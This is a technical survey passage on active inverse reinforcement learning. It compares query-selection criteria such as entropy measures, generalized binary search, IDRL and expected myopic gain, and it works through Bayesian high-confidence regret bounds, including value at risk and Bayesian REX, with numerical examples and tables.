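predictive action entropy = average entropy of the induced policies + expected information gain about the reward.

The average entropy of the induced policies is the expert's own choice noise. Reward-EIG subtracts it, whereas predictive action entropy leaves it in.

If four actions are equally good under every reward, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes each with probability 1/4. The predictive action entropy is 2 bits, but it is all noise, so the learner has nothing to learn there. In a state where the learner doesn't know which of two actions is best but knows that the other two are terrible, the entropy is at most about 1 bit. A learner that asks about the state with the highest entropy therefore picks the tied state every time. Bajgar and colleagues point out that three tied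 actions are enough, since they give 1.58 bits, and that if the learner may ask about terminal states, where actions have no effect, it will always ask there. In their "jail" gridworld such a learner asked only about the jail, and in a random gridworld it stopped making much progress after about 50 questions.

The measure can still work where ties are rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) tests several ways of using the predictive action distribution to choose questions in random MDPs, starting from a single demonstrated action. All of them led to faster learning than random data collection. Exact ties are unusual in random MDPs, which may be why the noise did little harm.

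Policy entropy gives the right answer for the four tied actions, because every sampled policy assigns each action 0.25, so all the samples fall in the same interval. It can give the wrong answer when the learner has to infer the tie from demonstrations. In the two-action task with equal true rewards, a typical posterior after 1,000 demonstrations gives the first action a probability within a few percentage points of 0.5. If K is 10, 0.5 is the boundary between two intervals, so about half the samples fall on each side and the policy entropy stays near 1 bit however many demonstrations follow. If K is 11, 0.5 is the middle of an interval, and the policy entropy is about 0.04 bits. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a K that is not a multiple of the number of actions likely to tie.

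### A counterexample and what the intervals do to it

Bajgar and colleagues object to policy entropy for a different reason. Their example has two states with two actions each, and β is 2. In the "obvious" state, one action has a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other has a reward of 1, so the learner already knows which to take. In the "open" state, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner cannot tell which is better or whether they tie. Bajgar and colleagues calculate a policy entropy of 1.0 for the obvious state and 0.860 for the open one, so choosing the state with the higher entropy would send the learner to the one where it already knows what to do.

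Their calculation leaves out the intervals. In the obvious state, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.9997 if its reward is 5 and 0.99999 if its reward is 7. Without intervals, these are distinct, equally likely values, so the entropy is one bit. With K = 10, both values fall in the top interval, and the policy entropy of the obvious state drops to 0. The open state has three possible probabilities, 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, which fall in different intervals, so its policy entropy stays at 0.860. The method as Lopes and colleagues defined it therefore correctly queries the expert about the open state, and would do so for any K from 2 to 2,981.

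The objection applies again if the obvious action is better by 0.5 or 1 instead of by 4 or 6. The expert then takes it with probability 0.73 or 0.88. These probabilities are in different intervals when K is 10, so the policy entropy is 1 bit again. The table compares the measures on all three states.

| Score in bits | Better action unknown | Better action known, by 4 or 6 | Better action known, by 0.5 or 1 |
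|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy, no intervals | 0.860 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Policy entropy, K = 10 | 0.860 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Policy entropy, K = 10, greedy policies | 0.860 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive action entropy | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Expected information gain about the reward | 0.085 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |

A greedy policy takes only the best action, dividing its choices evenly if several tie. It depends on which action is best but not by how much, so both states with a known better action score zero. Using greedy policies also avoids Reward-EIG's mistake in the earlier pair of one-step choices, since the policy entropy is 0 for the choice between the safe and the dangerous action and 1 bit for the choice where the learner doesn't know which action is better.

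Lopes and colleagues' definition works with either Boltzmann or greedy policies, but the choice between them matters more than the number of intervals. A learner that replaces rewards with Boltzmann policies discards only the directions in reward space that demonstrations cannot identify, so the expected information gain about the policy equals the gain about the reward. The learner has to compare greedy policies to discard reward differences that demonstrations can reveal but the apprentice cannot use.

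With greedy policies, if two actions are worth the same, the learner never becomes sure which is better, so the policy entropy stays near 1 bit even after thousands of demonstrations. The learner can avoid getting stuck on such a state if it scores states on the expected fall in disagreement instead of the current level. For two tied actions, the expected fall is only about 0.3/n nats after n demonstrations, so other states soon score higher.

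### Generalized binary search

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their method on greedy policies. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and computes the greedy policy of each. If two candidates have the same greedy policy, it keeps one of them and gives it their combined probability. Before its first query, the learner has therefore merged rewards that differ only in how much worse they make a bad action.

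For each state s, the learner then computes

W(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of Σ p(h) h(s, a),

where p(h) is the current probability of candidate policy h, and h(s, a) is +1 if a is optimal under that policy and −1 if it isn't. When each policy has one best action per state, W is twice the probability of the leading action, minus 1. It is 1 if all the candidates agree and 0 if the leading action has a probability of one half. The learner asks about the state with the lowest W. There is one exception: if two groups of states have different leading actions because of a single candidate policy, the learner may ask there instead, which tests that policy directly.

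After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate that recommended the observed action by a large factor and the probability of every other candidate by a small one (0.9 and 0.1 in the tests). This model of the expert is cruder than the Boltzmann model because its expert errs equally often whether the mistake is trivial or disastrous.

In return, Melo and Lopes can prove how fast the search converges. With H candidates, the probability that the leading policy is wrong after t answers is at most H(1 − λ)ᵗ, where λ depends on the expert's error rate and on how evenly the available questions divide the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, and the learner assumes an error rate of 20%. In the best case, λ is about 0.094, and with 500 candidates the leading policy is at least 95% likely to be correct after 99 answers. Reaching the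 same confidence with 5,000 candidates would take only 24 more answers.

The proof assumes that the true policy is on the list and that each candidate has a single best action in every state. It also requires that any two groups of states be connected by a chain of groups in which the recommended action changes for only one candidate at each step. This last condition fails when rewards are unrestricted. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10⁶⁰, and Melo and Lopes conclude that active questions can then bring only a negligible improvement, which is consistent with the earlier null result.

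The learner must also overestimate the expert's error rate. If it uses the exact rate, λ is zero and the bound is vacuous. Melo and Lopes used the exact rate in their own experiments, so their good results are not evidence for the theorem.

Those experiments started from 500 candidate rewards that always included the true one. In a simulated driving task with 16,875 states, the learner singled out the right policy after about 10 questions, close to the nine needed if each question halved the candidates. A maze of 900 states took about 20 questions. Melo and Lopes suggest this was because the maze had a reward only at its goal, so many candidates agreed in most of the rooms. In small random MDPs, their learner picked the optimal action slightly more often than two rival methods did, but this had little effect on the value its policy lost.

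When several actions can be optimal, the learner aims to find just one of them in each state. It stops once W exceeds a threshold in every state. A threshold of 0.9, for instance, requires each state to have at least one action that is optimal with probability above 95%. Exact ties cause no difficulty, because if two actions are optimal under every candidate, W is already 1 and the learner does not need to ask.

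Merging rewards that induce the same policy still treats two policies that differ in one unimportant state as different hypotheses. Ellis and colleagues allow for degrees of similarity by having the designer state which differences between rewards matter. The learner draws pairs of rewards once, instead of sampling a new posterior for each possible answer. It scores how similar each pair is and weights the score by the probability that both rewards would produce that answer. If the score were 1 for rewards with the same greedy policy and 0 otherwise, the learner would look for the question most likely to leave two rewards drawn from the posterior with the same policy. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain about the reward parameters is another special case. In their experiments, the rewards they learned transferred to new domains up to 85% better than those learned with information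 gain.

### Asking what separates the plausible policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) compares policies by the reward they would collect. The learner can ask an expert to rate states or compare trajectories, and it aims to find a good policy with few questions.

In one example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. The robot can choose the route with ratings of just those two foods, whereas learning the full reward would require ratings of all four.

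Suppose the four rewards are independent, each with variance 1, and the expert's ratings are exact. The difference in return between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has variance 2. Rating the cherry or the pear leaves that variance at 2. Rating the apple reduces it to 1, and then rating the corn reduces it to 0. Yet all four ratings are equally informative about the reward function as a whole.

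Lindner and colleagues considered asking which question reveals most about the identity of the optimal policy, and rejected the idea for two reasons. The learner would have to keep a probability distribution over all possible policies, which is intractable. It would also spend questions on separating policies with nearly the same return. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), therefore works as follows:

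1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find a near-optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Compute the learner's belief about the return G of each candidate. The return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it, so it follows directly from the belief about the reward.
3. Pick the two candidates π₁ and π₂ for which the difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), has the highest entropy.
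4. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

If the beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, steps 3 and 4 reduce to comparing variances, which the learner can compute exactly. Shaping affects neither the difference in return nor regret.

The advantage was large in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with an expert rating short clips of movement. After 20 questions, a swimming robot trained with IDRL had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to be informative about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the regrets were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL began with clips near the starting point and moved farther along the corridor as its policy improved, while the other two methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more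 accurate overall.

IDRL took about 40 hours of computation per run on these tasks, compared with two to three for the simpler methods. Computing the candidate policies only once, at the start, reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but raised the regret to 7.6 and 12.

Results elsewhere were less clear. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. Across eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but it did worse than asking random questions in a few, including the half-cheetah running task. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation came from the pool of questions available to each learner, since IDRL also drew questions from the behaviour of its candidate policies.

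The corridor results probably overstate how much a learner would gain from measuring policy disagreement when it asks for demonstrations rather than ratings. An expert who rates foods will rate even a pear that nobody could reach, so a learner that tries to learn the whole reward can waste many questions. An expert who demonstrates a route reveals only preferences that affect the choice of route, so demonstrations exclude some irrelevant information however the learner chooses its questions.

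## Computing a high-confidence bound on regret from reward samples

Brown and Niekum show how to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the value a policy might lose, using the reward samples that Bayesian IRL already produces. The bound is a single number in units of reward, so anyone deciding whether to deploy the policy can compare it with the loss they are willing to accept.

### What cancels in a comparison of two policies

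Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as does adding a constant to the reward in a task that never ends. Neither changes regret, so uncertainty about them adds nothing to the spread of regret, even when it accounts for most of the spread in the rewards.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this cancellation to compare policies when the demonstrator is randomness-seeking. They treat the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities as the reward. It almost always differs from the true reward, but only by shaping, so it gives the right difference in value between any two policies. In the two-action task, the demonstrator chose the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Their logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1, as the true rewards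 do. The method works only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the demonstrator acted.

Doubling every reward doubles the regret, but an optimal demonstrator's choices don't reveal the scale of the rewards. Regret would therefore have no upper limit without a convention that fixes the scale. Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 (an L1 norm of 1).

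This convention makes the unit of regret depend on the reward's zero point. Suppose two kinds of terrain have weights 0.6 and 0.4, so that each step on the worse one gives 0.2 less reward. Subtracting 0.5 from both and rescaling gives 0.5 and −0.5, which also satisfy the constraint. In a task that never ends, the two reward functions have the same optimal policy, but under the second, each step on the worse terrain gives 1 less reward, a difference five times as large. A regret of 0.1 can therefore be trivial in one task and serious in another, which is why later work divides regret by the gap in expected return between the optimal policy and a random one.

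### From sampled rewards to a bound

Each reward in the posterior assigns some regret to the policy under evaluation, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution of regret. The value at risk at level α is the α-quantile of that distribution. Brown and Niekum bound it in four steps:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior with MCMC.
2. For each reward, find the value of its optimal policy and subtract the value of the policy under evaluation.
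3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th regret, where k is large enough that this regret lies above the α-quantile with confidence 1 − δ.

The policy can come from anywhere. It may be the apprentice's, a hand-written controller or one trained for a different task.

The level α sets how much of the posterior the bound should cover, while δ accounts only for the error from using a finite number of samples. Drawing more samples reduces this error but does not change the quantile itself. To lower the quantile, the learner needs more demonstrations, a more informative prior or a better policy.

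In the two-action task, the value at risk at α = 0.95 is 2.33 before any demonstrations, about 0.15 after 10, and zero after 100. If the two actions are worth the same, the value at risk is about 0.33 after 100 evenly split demonstrations and 0.03 after 10,000, even though it is still uncertain which action is better.

Value at risk does not reflect how large the regret is beyond the quantile. A policy with zero regret under 96% of the posterior and a regret of 10 under the other 4% has a value at risk of zero at α = 0.95. Its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5%, is 8. Brown and Niekum chose value at risk because it is familiar and easy to compute, and they note that any other risk measure computed from samples could replace it.

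### Choosing the order statistic

Sorted samples are called order statistics, and the binomial distribution determines which one to use. Each independent sample has probability α of falling below the true α-quantile. The k-th smallest sample lies above the quantile if at most k − 1 samples fall below it. Brown and Niekum approximate the binomial by a normal distribution, which gives

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

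where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

With α = 0.95 and 100 samples, this is 95 + 3.59 − 0.5 = 98.09, so the bound is the 99th smallest regret. With 1,000 samples, it is 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, so the bound is the 961st. The margin for sampling error shrinks from 4% of the samples to 1.1%.

The approximation can select a sample that is slightly too low. Under the exact binomial, the 961st of 1,000 samples lies above the quantile with only 94.0% confidence, so the learner needs the 962nd, which gives 95.7%. For 100 samples, the approximation correctly selects the 99th. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) use the exact binomial in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula returns 961 for 1,000 samples, which is correct if the program counts from zero, because entry 961 is then the 962nd.

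With too few samples, even the largest sampled regret is not a high-confidence bound on the α-quantile. All N samples fall below the quantile with probability αᴺ, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99. The normal approximation can still return an index when there are too few samples. With 30 samples and α = 0.95, it returns the 30th, which gives only 79% confidence.

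All these figures assume independent draws, but each step of an MCMC chain starts from the previous one. In their gridworld experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th reward to reduce the correlation. That leaves about 495 samples, and at α = 0.99 the bound is the second largest regret among them. This thinning may not remove all the correlation. If 1,000 correlated draws gave only as much information about the quantile as 100 independent ones, the learner should use roughly the 986th regret instead of the 962nd. If the chain never reaches some group of plausible rewards, changing the index cannot correct for the omission.

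The calculation also assumes that the policy was fixed before the samples were drawn. Brown and Niekum break this assumption when they show how to use the bound to improve a policy. Their agent is given one demonstration on a small grid, which shows that red cells are worse than white ones but not by how much. It starts from the policy for the most likely reward, which crosses some red cells. It then repeatedly changes the action in the one state where doing so most reduces the value at risk, and ends with a policy that avoids red. Avoiding red is sensible, but a policy tuned to a particular set of samples will tend to look better on them than on the full posterior. Computing the final bound from a fresh set of samples would solve this problem.

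### Feature counts and the older bounds

Earlier bounds on regret used feature counts instead of a posterior. A policy's feature counts are the expected discounted total of each feature it collects. If μ(π) is the vector of these counts, the policy's value is w·μ(π) for reward weights w, so two policies with the same feature counts have the same value under any weights.

Brown and Niekum derive a worst-case bound from this as a baseline for their own bound. If the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts μ*, the regret of a policy π is w·(μ* − μ(π)). When the absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on the feature with the largest absolute difference. If the counts for three features differ by 0.5, −2 and 1, the bound is 2. This bound assumes that the demonstrator cared only about the second feature, even if the demonstrations make that implausible.

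In practice, the learner has to estimate μ* by averaging over demonstrated trajectories. Abbeel and Ng in 2004, and Syed and Schapire in 2008, worked out how many trajectories make the estimate good enough. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. In Brown and Niekum's restatement, for k features, an allowed loss of ε and confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

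m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² (Abbeel and Ng),

m ≥ 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² (Syed and Schapire).

The second bound, which Brown and Niekum call tighter, is tighter than the first only with more than nine features. With four features, it requires 2.25 times as many demonstrations as the first. Trinh and colleagues tabulate both bounds.

| Demonstrations required for an allowed loss of | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
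|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

These numbers are so large partly because they are divided by (ε(1 − γ))². Halving the allowed loss ε quadruples the requirement, and a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies it by 400. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for trajectories that vary as much as possible, and the bounds have to hold for every set of weights, including those that the demonstrations make implausible.

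Feature counts also discard most of the information in a demonstration. If an expert takes a long detour around lava, that one trajectory is strong evidence that lava is bad, because the expert gave up a shorter route. A feature count records only that the expert spent no time on lava. To interpret the detour, the learner has to know the alternatives, which the action values in the Boltzmann likelihood provide.

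The table exaggerates the difference because Trinh and colleagues describe the thresholds as normalised regret, but the counts are what the formulas give for raw regret with four features, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence. If the gap between the optimal and random policies were 5, a normalised regret of 0.1 would be a raw regret of 0.5, and the counts in the 0.1 column would fall to those in the 0.5 column. That would still be tens of thousands of complete trajectories, whereas the value-at-risk bound of Trinh and colleagues came close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a 5 × 5 gridworld with four features.

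A newer guarantee of this kind is even looser. Bajgar and colleagues call a policy probably approximately correct when the posterior probability that its regret exceeds a tolerance ε is small enough, which amounts to a limit on value at risk. They prove that a learner asking a noisy demonstrator the most informative questions will find such a policy, and they bound the expected number of questions. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 10% chance of exceeding it, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In their experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with β = 4, a variant of their learner met this criterion within 50 questions.

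The theorem proves that the process ends, which an experiment cannot do. But its limit is set before any data arrive, so it has to allow for the least informative answers. Brown and Niekum compute their bound once they have the demonstrations, so it reflects what the expert did.

### How the bounds compared in tests

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown weights, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The discount factor was 0.9. The demonstrator was optimal, each demonstration lasted 100 steps, and the learner assumed β = 100.

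For the comparison with Syed and Schapire, they evaluated policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, to which the older bound also applies.

| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, α = 0.95 | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 98% |
| Value at risk, α = 0.99 | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 100% |
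| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.9372, the value the new bound gave after one. Exactly one terrain type is active in each cell, so neither a feature count nor the regret can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After one demonstration the older bound is 142.59, which is uninformative because it is about fourteen times that maximum. At the reported rate of improvement, it would take about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10. The printed formula gives about 102 with these settings instead of 142.59, but that is also well above 10.

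Syed and Schapire's bound holds with 95% confidence whatever the true reward is, whereas the value-at-risk bound holds about 95% of the time on average over rewards drawn from the learner's prior, provided the model of the demonstrator is right. For some rewards, the value-at-risk bound could fail much more often. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same set over which their prior was uniform, so their test was favourable to the bound in this respect.

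Another experiment tested whether the bound works for bad policies, made by changing the optimal policy's action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than 95% of trials. After one demonstration, the error of the feature-count bound was about four times that of the loosest value-at-risk bound.

In the driving test, a car moved faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and could leave the road on either side. The reward depended on the lane and on collisions. The learner saw a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. The learner then had to rank three policies without knowing the reward. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

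| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Value at risk, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and aims for other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranked the safe driver last. That driver stayed mostly in the right lane, whereas the demonstrator used all three, so their lane counts differed a lot. Collisions took up few time steps, so hitting cars changed the counts much less. The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly because the demonstrator changed lanes freely but always avoided cars, which makes rewards that depend on collisions more likely than rewards that depend on lanes. However, a policy that hit almost 14 cars had a bound only 0.24 higher than one that hit none.

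### Bayesian REX and the policy that does nothing

To evaluate the likelihood of a reward, ordinary Bayesian IRL has to plan under it, which takes too long when the task is a video game. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided planning by replacing the demonstrator model. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from rankings. Someone states which of two trajectories is better, and the model assumes that trajectory j beats trajectory i with probability

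exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))),

where R is the total reward along a trajectory. To compute this, the learner only has to add up rewards along trajectories it already has.

A neural network converts each game screen into 64 features. Brown and colleagues trained it on the rankings and on side tasks such as predicting the next screen or the action taken between two screens. They then froze every layer except the last, so the reward became a weighted sum of the 64 features. The learner adds up the features along each demonstration once, so testing a new set of weights takes one dot product per demonstration.

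A laptop produced 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes from 12 ranked demonstrations (66 pairs). A single sample from ordinary Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours of training. Evaluating a policy is similarly fast, because the learner just runs the policy to estimate its feature counts and multiplies them by every sampled weight vector.

Brown and colleagues trained agents to play five Atari games using the average sampled reward, and the agents' average score beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout, the agents scored 391, while the best demonstration scored 32.

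The safety bound was the 5th percentile of a policy's total reward across the samples, without the correction for sampling error. The bound's most interesting test was on a policy that never pressed a button.

| Game and policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
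| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest mean but by far the lowest 5th percentile, so the bound showed that it was risky. In Breakout, the idle policy had a higher bound than the agent that actually played best. Brown and colleagues suggest that this agent looked risky because none of the demonstrations had reached the upper rows of bricks, so the learner could not rule out that hitting them was bad. When they added one trajectory from each of the two policies to the ranking and ran the inference again, the playing agent's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

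These figures bound the policy's total reward, not its regret, so adding a constant to the reward changes them. The idle Beam Rider policy lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, while the best partly trained agent lasted 2,965. Adding 0.001 to the reward at every step would raise the idle policy's return by about 100 and the agent's by about 3. The rankings provide little evidence about such a constant, because it cancels when two trajectories have equal length and changes the difference in return by only 1 when one is 1,000 steps longer. The prior helps to determine the constant, because it excludes weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return.

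Computing regret would have meant finding the optimal policy for every sampled reward, which is the planning that Bayesian REX was designed to avoid. Regret would also still have depended partly on any constant added to the reward at each step, because in a game that can end, such a constant changes which policy is optimal. It takes less computation to bound the difference in return between the policy and a reference policy over the same number of steps. The constant cancels, and the learner needs only one extra set of feature counts.

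### Newer methods for larger problems

Some of the reward models used to train language models on human preferences now have a similar Bayesian last layer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this layer's uncertainty to make the reward pessimistic. Training normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the posterior for a response's reward is Gaussian, the paper replaces the reward with the posterior mean, reduced by the variance divided by twice the penalty's weight. With a variance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, the reduction is 2.5 points.

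This discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward, but it does not bound how much value the finished policy may lose. It also uses the variance of the reward itself. People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so part of that variance may be uncertainty about a constant that all those responses share. That constant does not affect which response is best.

Van der Laan and colleagues bound policy values without a prior. They estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities and the transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning models, correct for the bias this introduces, and derive a confidence interval. The method can estimate how much a decision-maker would gain by re-optimising after some options are removed. The intervals become exact only as the number of trajectories grows, and every action must have some minimum probability in every state. The method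 therefore suits large behavioural datasets better than a robot learning from five demonstrations.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the Bayesian approach but avoids repeated planning. It fits a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over optimal action values, from which the reward can be computed in one step. With 20 demonstrations per game, it learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from screen images, scoring 19.7 and 701. A leading method that learns only a single estimate scored 20.0 and 740.

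Action values also make regret convenient to compute. Bajgar and colleagues use the fact that a policy's regret equals the discounted sum of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the states it visits. A learner with sampled action values could therefore run its policy and add up these discounted losses to get one regret per sample. Independent draws from a Gaussian are easy to generate, so the order-statistic calculation would need no correction for correlation. However, the bound would apply to the Gaussian approximation rather than the true posterior.

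In 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, the approximation's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier variational method. But policies chosen to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior scored 49.7 with the approximation and 62.1 with MCMC samples, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100 under the true reward. The paper takes this as a sign that the approximation is less accurate in the tail, the part of the distribution that determines value at risk.

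## Choosing questions by the value at stake

A learner that can compute its regret can also use it to decide what to ask. The most direct method calculates how much the expert's answer to each possible question would improve the apprentice policy. This takes a lot of planning, so later methods use substitutes that require less computation, such as the largest plausible regret in each state.

### Expected myopic gain

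*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) introduced the direct calculation for an agent that can ask its human operator about an environment it only partly knows. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) adapted it to asking what the expert would do in a given state, the usual question in active IRL.

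Suppose the expert answers a question about state s with action a. The learner updates its posterior, and the mean reward changes from r̄ to r̄′. Let π be the optimal policy for r̄, which is what the apprentice would have done without the answer, and let π′ be the optimal policy for r̄′. The gain from the answer is

Gain(s, a) = V(π′, r̄′) − V(π, r̄′),

where V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward r from the agent's current state. The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the actions the expert might take:

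EMG(s) = Σ P(a | s, D) × Gain(s, a).

Here P(a | s, D) is the Boltzmann probability of the action, averaged over the posterior. The learner asks the question with the highest expected myopic gain (EMG) if that gain exceeds the cost of asking.

Both values in the gain use the reward estimate after the answer. Otherwise, an answer that lowers the apprentice's expected value would seem worthless, even if it led to a better choice. Suppose the apprentice plans to take an action it believes is worth 5, and the alternative is worth 3. An answer then lowers its estimate of the first action to 1, so it switches to the alternative. Its expected value has dropped from 5 to 3, but without the answer it would have received only 1, so the gain is 2.

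The formula depends only on the mean reward because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The learner therefore plans once for each possible answer instead of once for each plausible reward. It must average the reward functions rather than their parameters. For example, suppose a single goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. Averaging the reward functions assigns half the goal's reward to each end, whereas averaging the goal's position puts all of the reward in the middle, where the goal cannot be.

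Expected myopic gain is also the expected reduction in the learner's expected regret. Expected regret is the value of the best policy for each plausible reward, averaged over those rewards, minus the expected value of the apprentice policy. Asking a question doesn't change the first term on average, so any expected improvement in the apprentice policy reduces expected regret by the same amount. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, proves that expected myopic gain is never negative.

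Choosing questions by how much they reduce expected regret avoids the mistake that Reward-EIG made in the earlier pair of one-step choices. There, the learner asked about a dangerous action that the apprentice's policy already avoided, and didn't find out which of two other actions was better by 0.5. No answer about the dangerous action would change the policy, so that question has a gain of zero. The choice between the other two actions has an expected regret of 0.25 before any demonstration. With β = 1, the expert takes the better action 62% of the time, so an apprentice that copies one demonstration is wrong 38% of the time. This lowers the expected regret to 0.19, so the gain is 0.06.

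The discount factor also affects which questions matter. In a puddle world of 441 cells, Cohn and colleagues found that the learner favoured questions relevant to the area around the start when the discount factor was low. When it was 0.999, the learner concentrated on the area around the goal, because a brief penalty on the way was negligible compared with the reward the agent would collect there.

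### One question or several

Cohn and colleagues prove that the question with the highest gain is optimal if the agent may ask exactly one question in its current state and must never change its policy again after the answer. The proof is short because the formula calculates exactly what such an agent would earn.

A learner that may ask more than once can do better, because an answer may be useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose the learner is 80% sure which of two actions is better, the difference is 0.5 and β is 1. One demonstration of the other action would lower its confidence to 71%, a second to 60% and a third to 47%, so it would take three to change its choice. No single answer can change the apprentice's policy, so the expected myopic gain is zero, even though the policy's expected regret is 0.1 and a series of demonstrations could reduce it. If every available question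 is like this, the myopic gain gives the learner no basis for choosing between them.

To plan a whole sequence of questions, the learner must treat its own beliefs as part of the state and solve the resulting MDP, which is intractable except in the smallest problems. In tests on small problems, choosing one question at a time lost little value. In a nine-state grid, two questions chosen this way added 1.17 to the agent's value when it didn't know the transition probabilities and 2.31 when it didn't know the rewards, compared with 1.25 and 2.13 for the best pair fixed in advance. Choosing one question at a time can beat a fixed pair because the learner can adapt its second question to the first answer.

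The agent may also do better by waiting to ask. In the same grid, Cohn and colleagues tried postponing the question until an answer could change the agent's next action. When the transition probabilities were unknown, this raised the value of a single question from 0.72 to 0.87, because the agent could first see which hazard it was near. When the rewards were unknown, waiting made no difference.

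The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With 100 states and four actions, the learner has to update its posterior and solve an MDP 400 times to choose one question. In a driving task, Cohn and colleagues found that scoring a question by policy entropy was about 200 times faster than computing its gain. They therefore tested a hybrid that uses policy entropy to rank a random set of candidate questions and computes the gain only for the highest-ranked ones.

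*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same calculation to assistants that can either ask about a user's request or act on it. A user may correct a wrong action, so the assistant includes the value of that correction when it decides whether to act first.

### ActiveVaR

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid simulating answers altogether. Their method, ActiveVaR, computes the value at risk separately for each state in which the apprentice might start:

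1. Draw rewards from the posterior. The apprentice policy is the optimal policy for the most probable one.
2. Find the value at risk of the apprentice's regret from each state, for example at α = 0.95.
3. Ask the expert for an action in the state where the value at risk is highest, and add the answer to the demonstrations.

The learner repeats these steps until the highest value at risk falls below a threshold.

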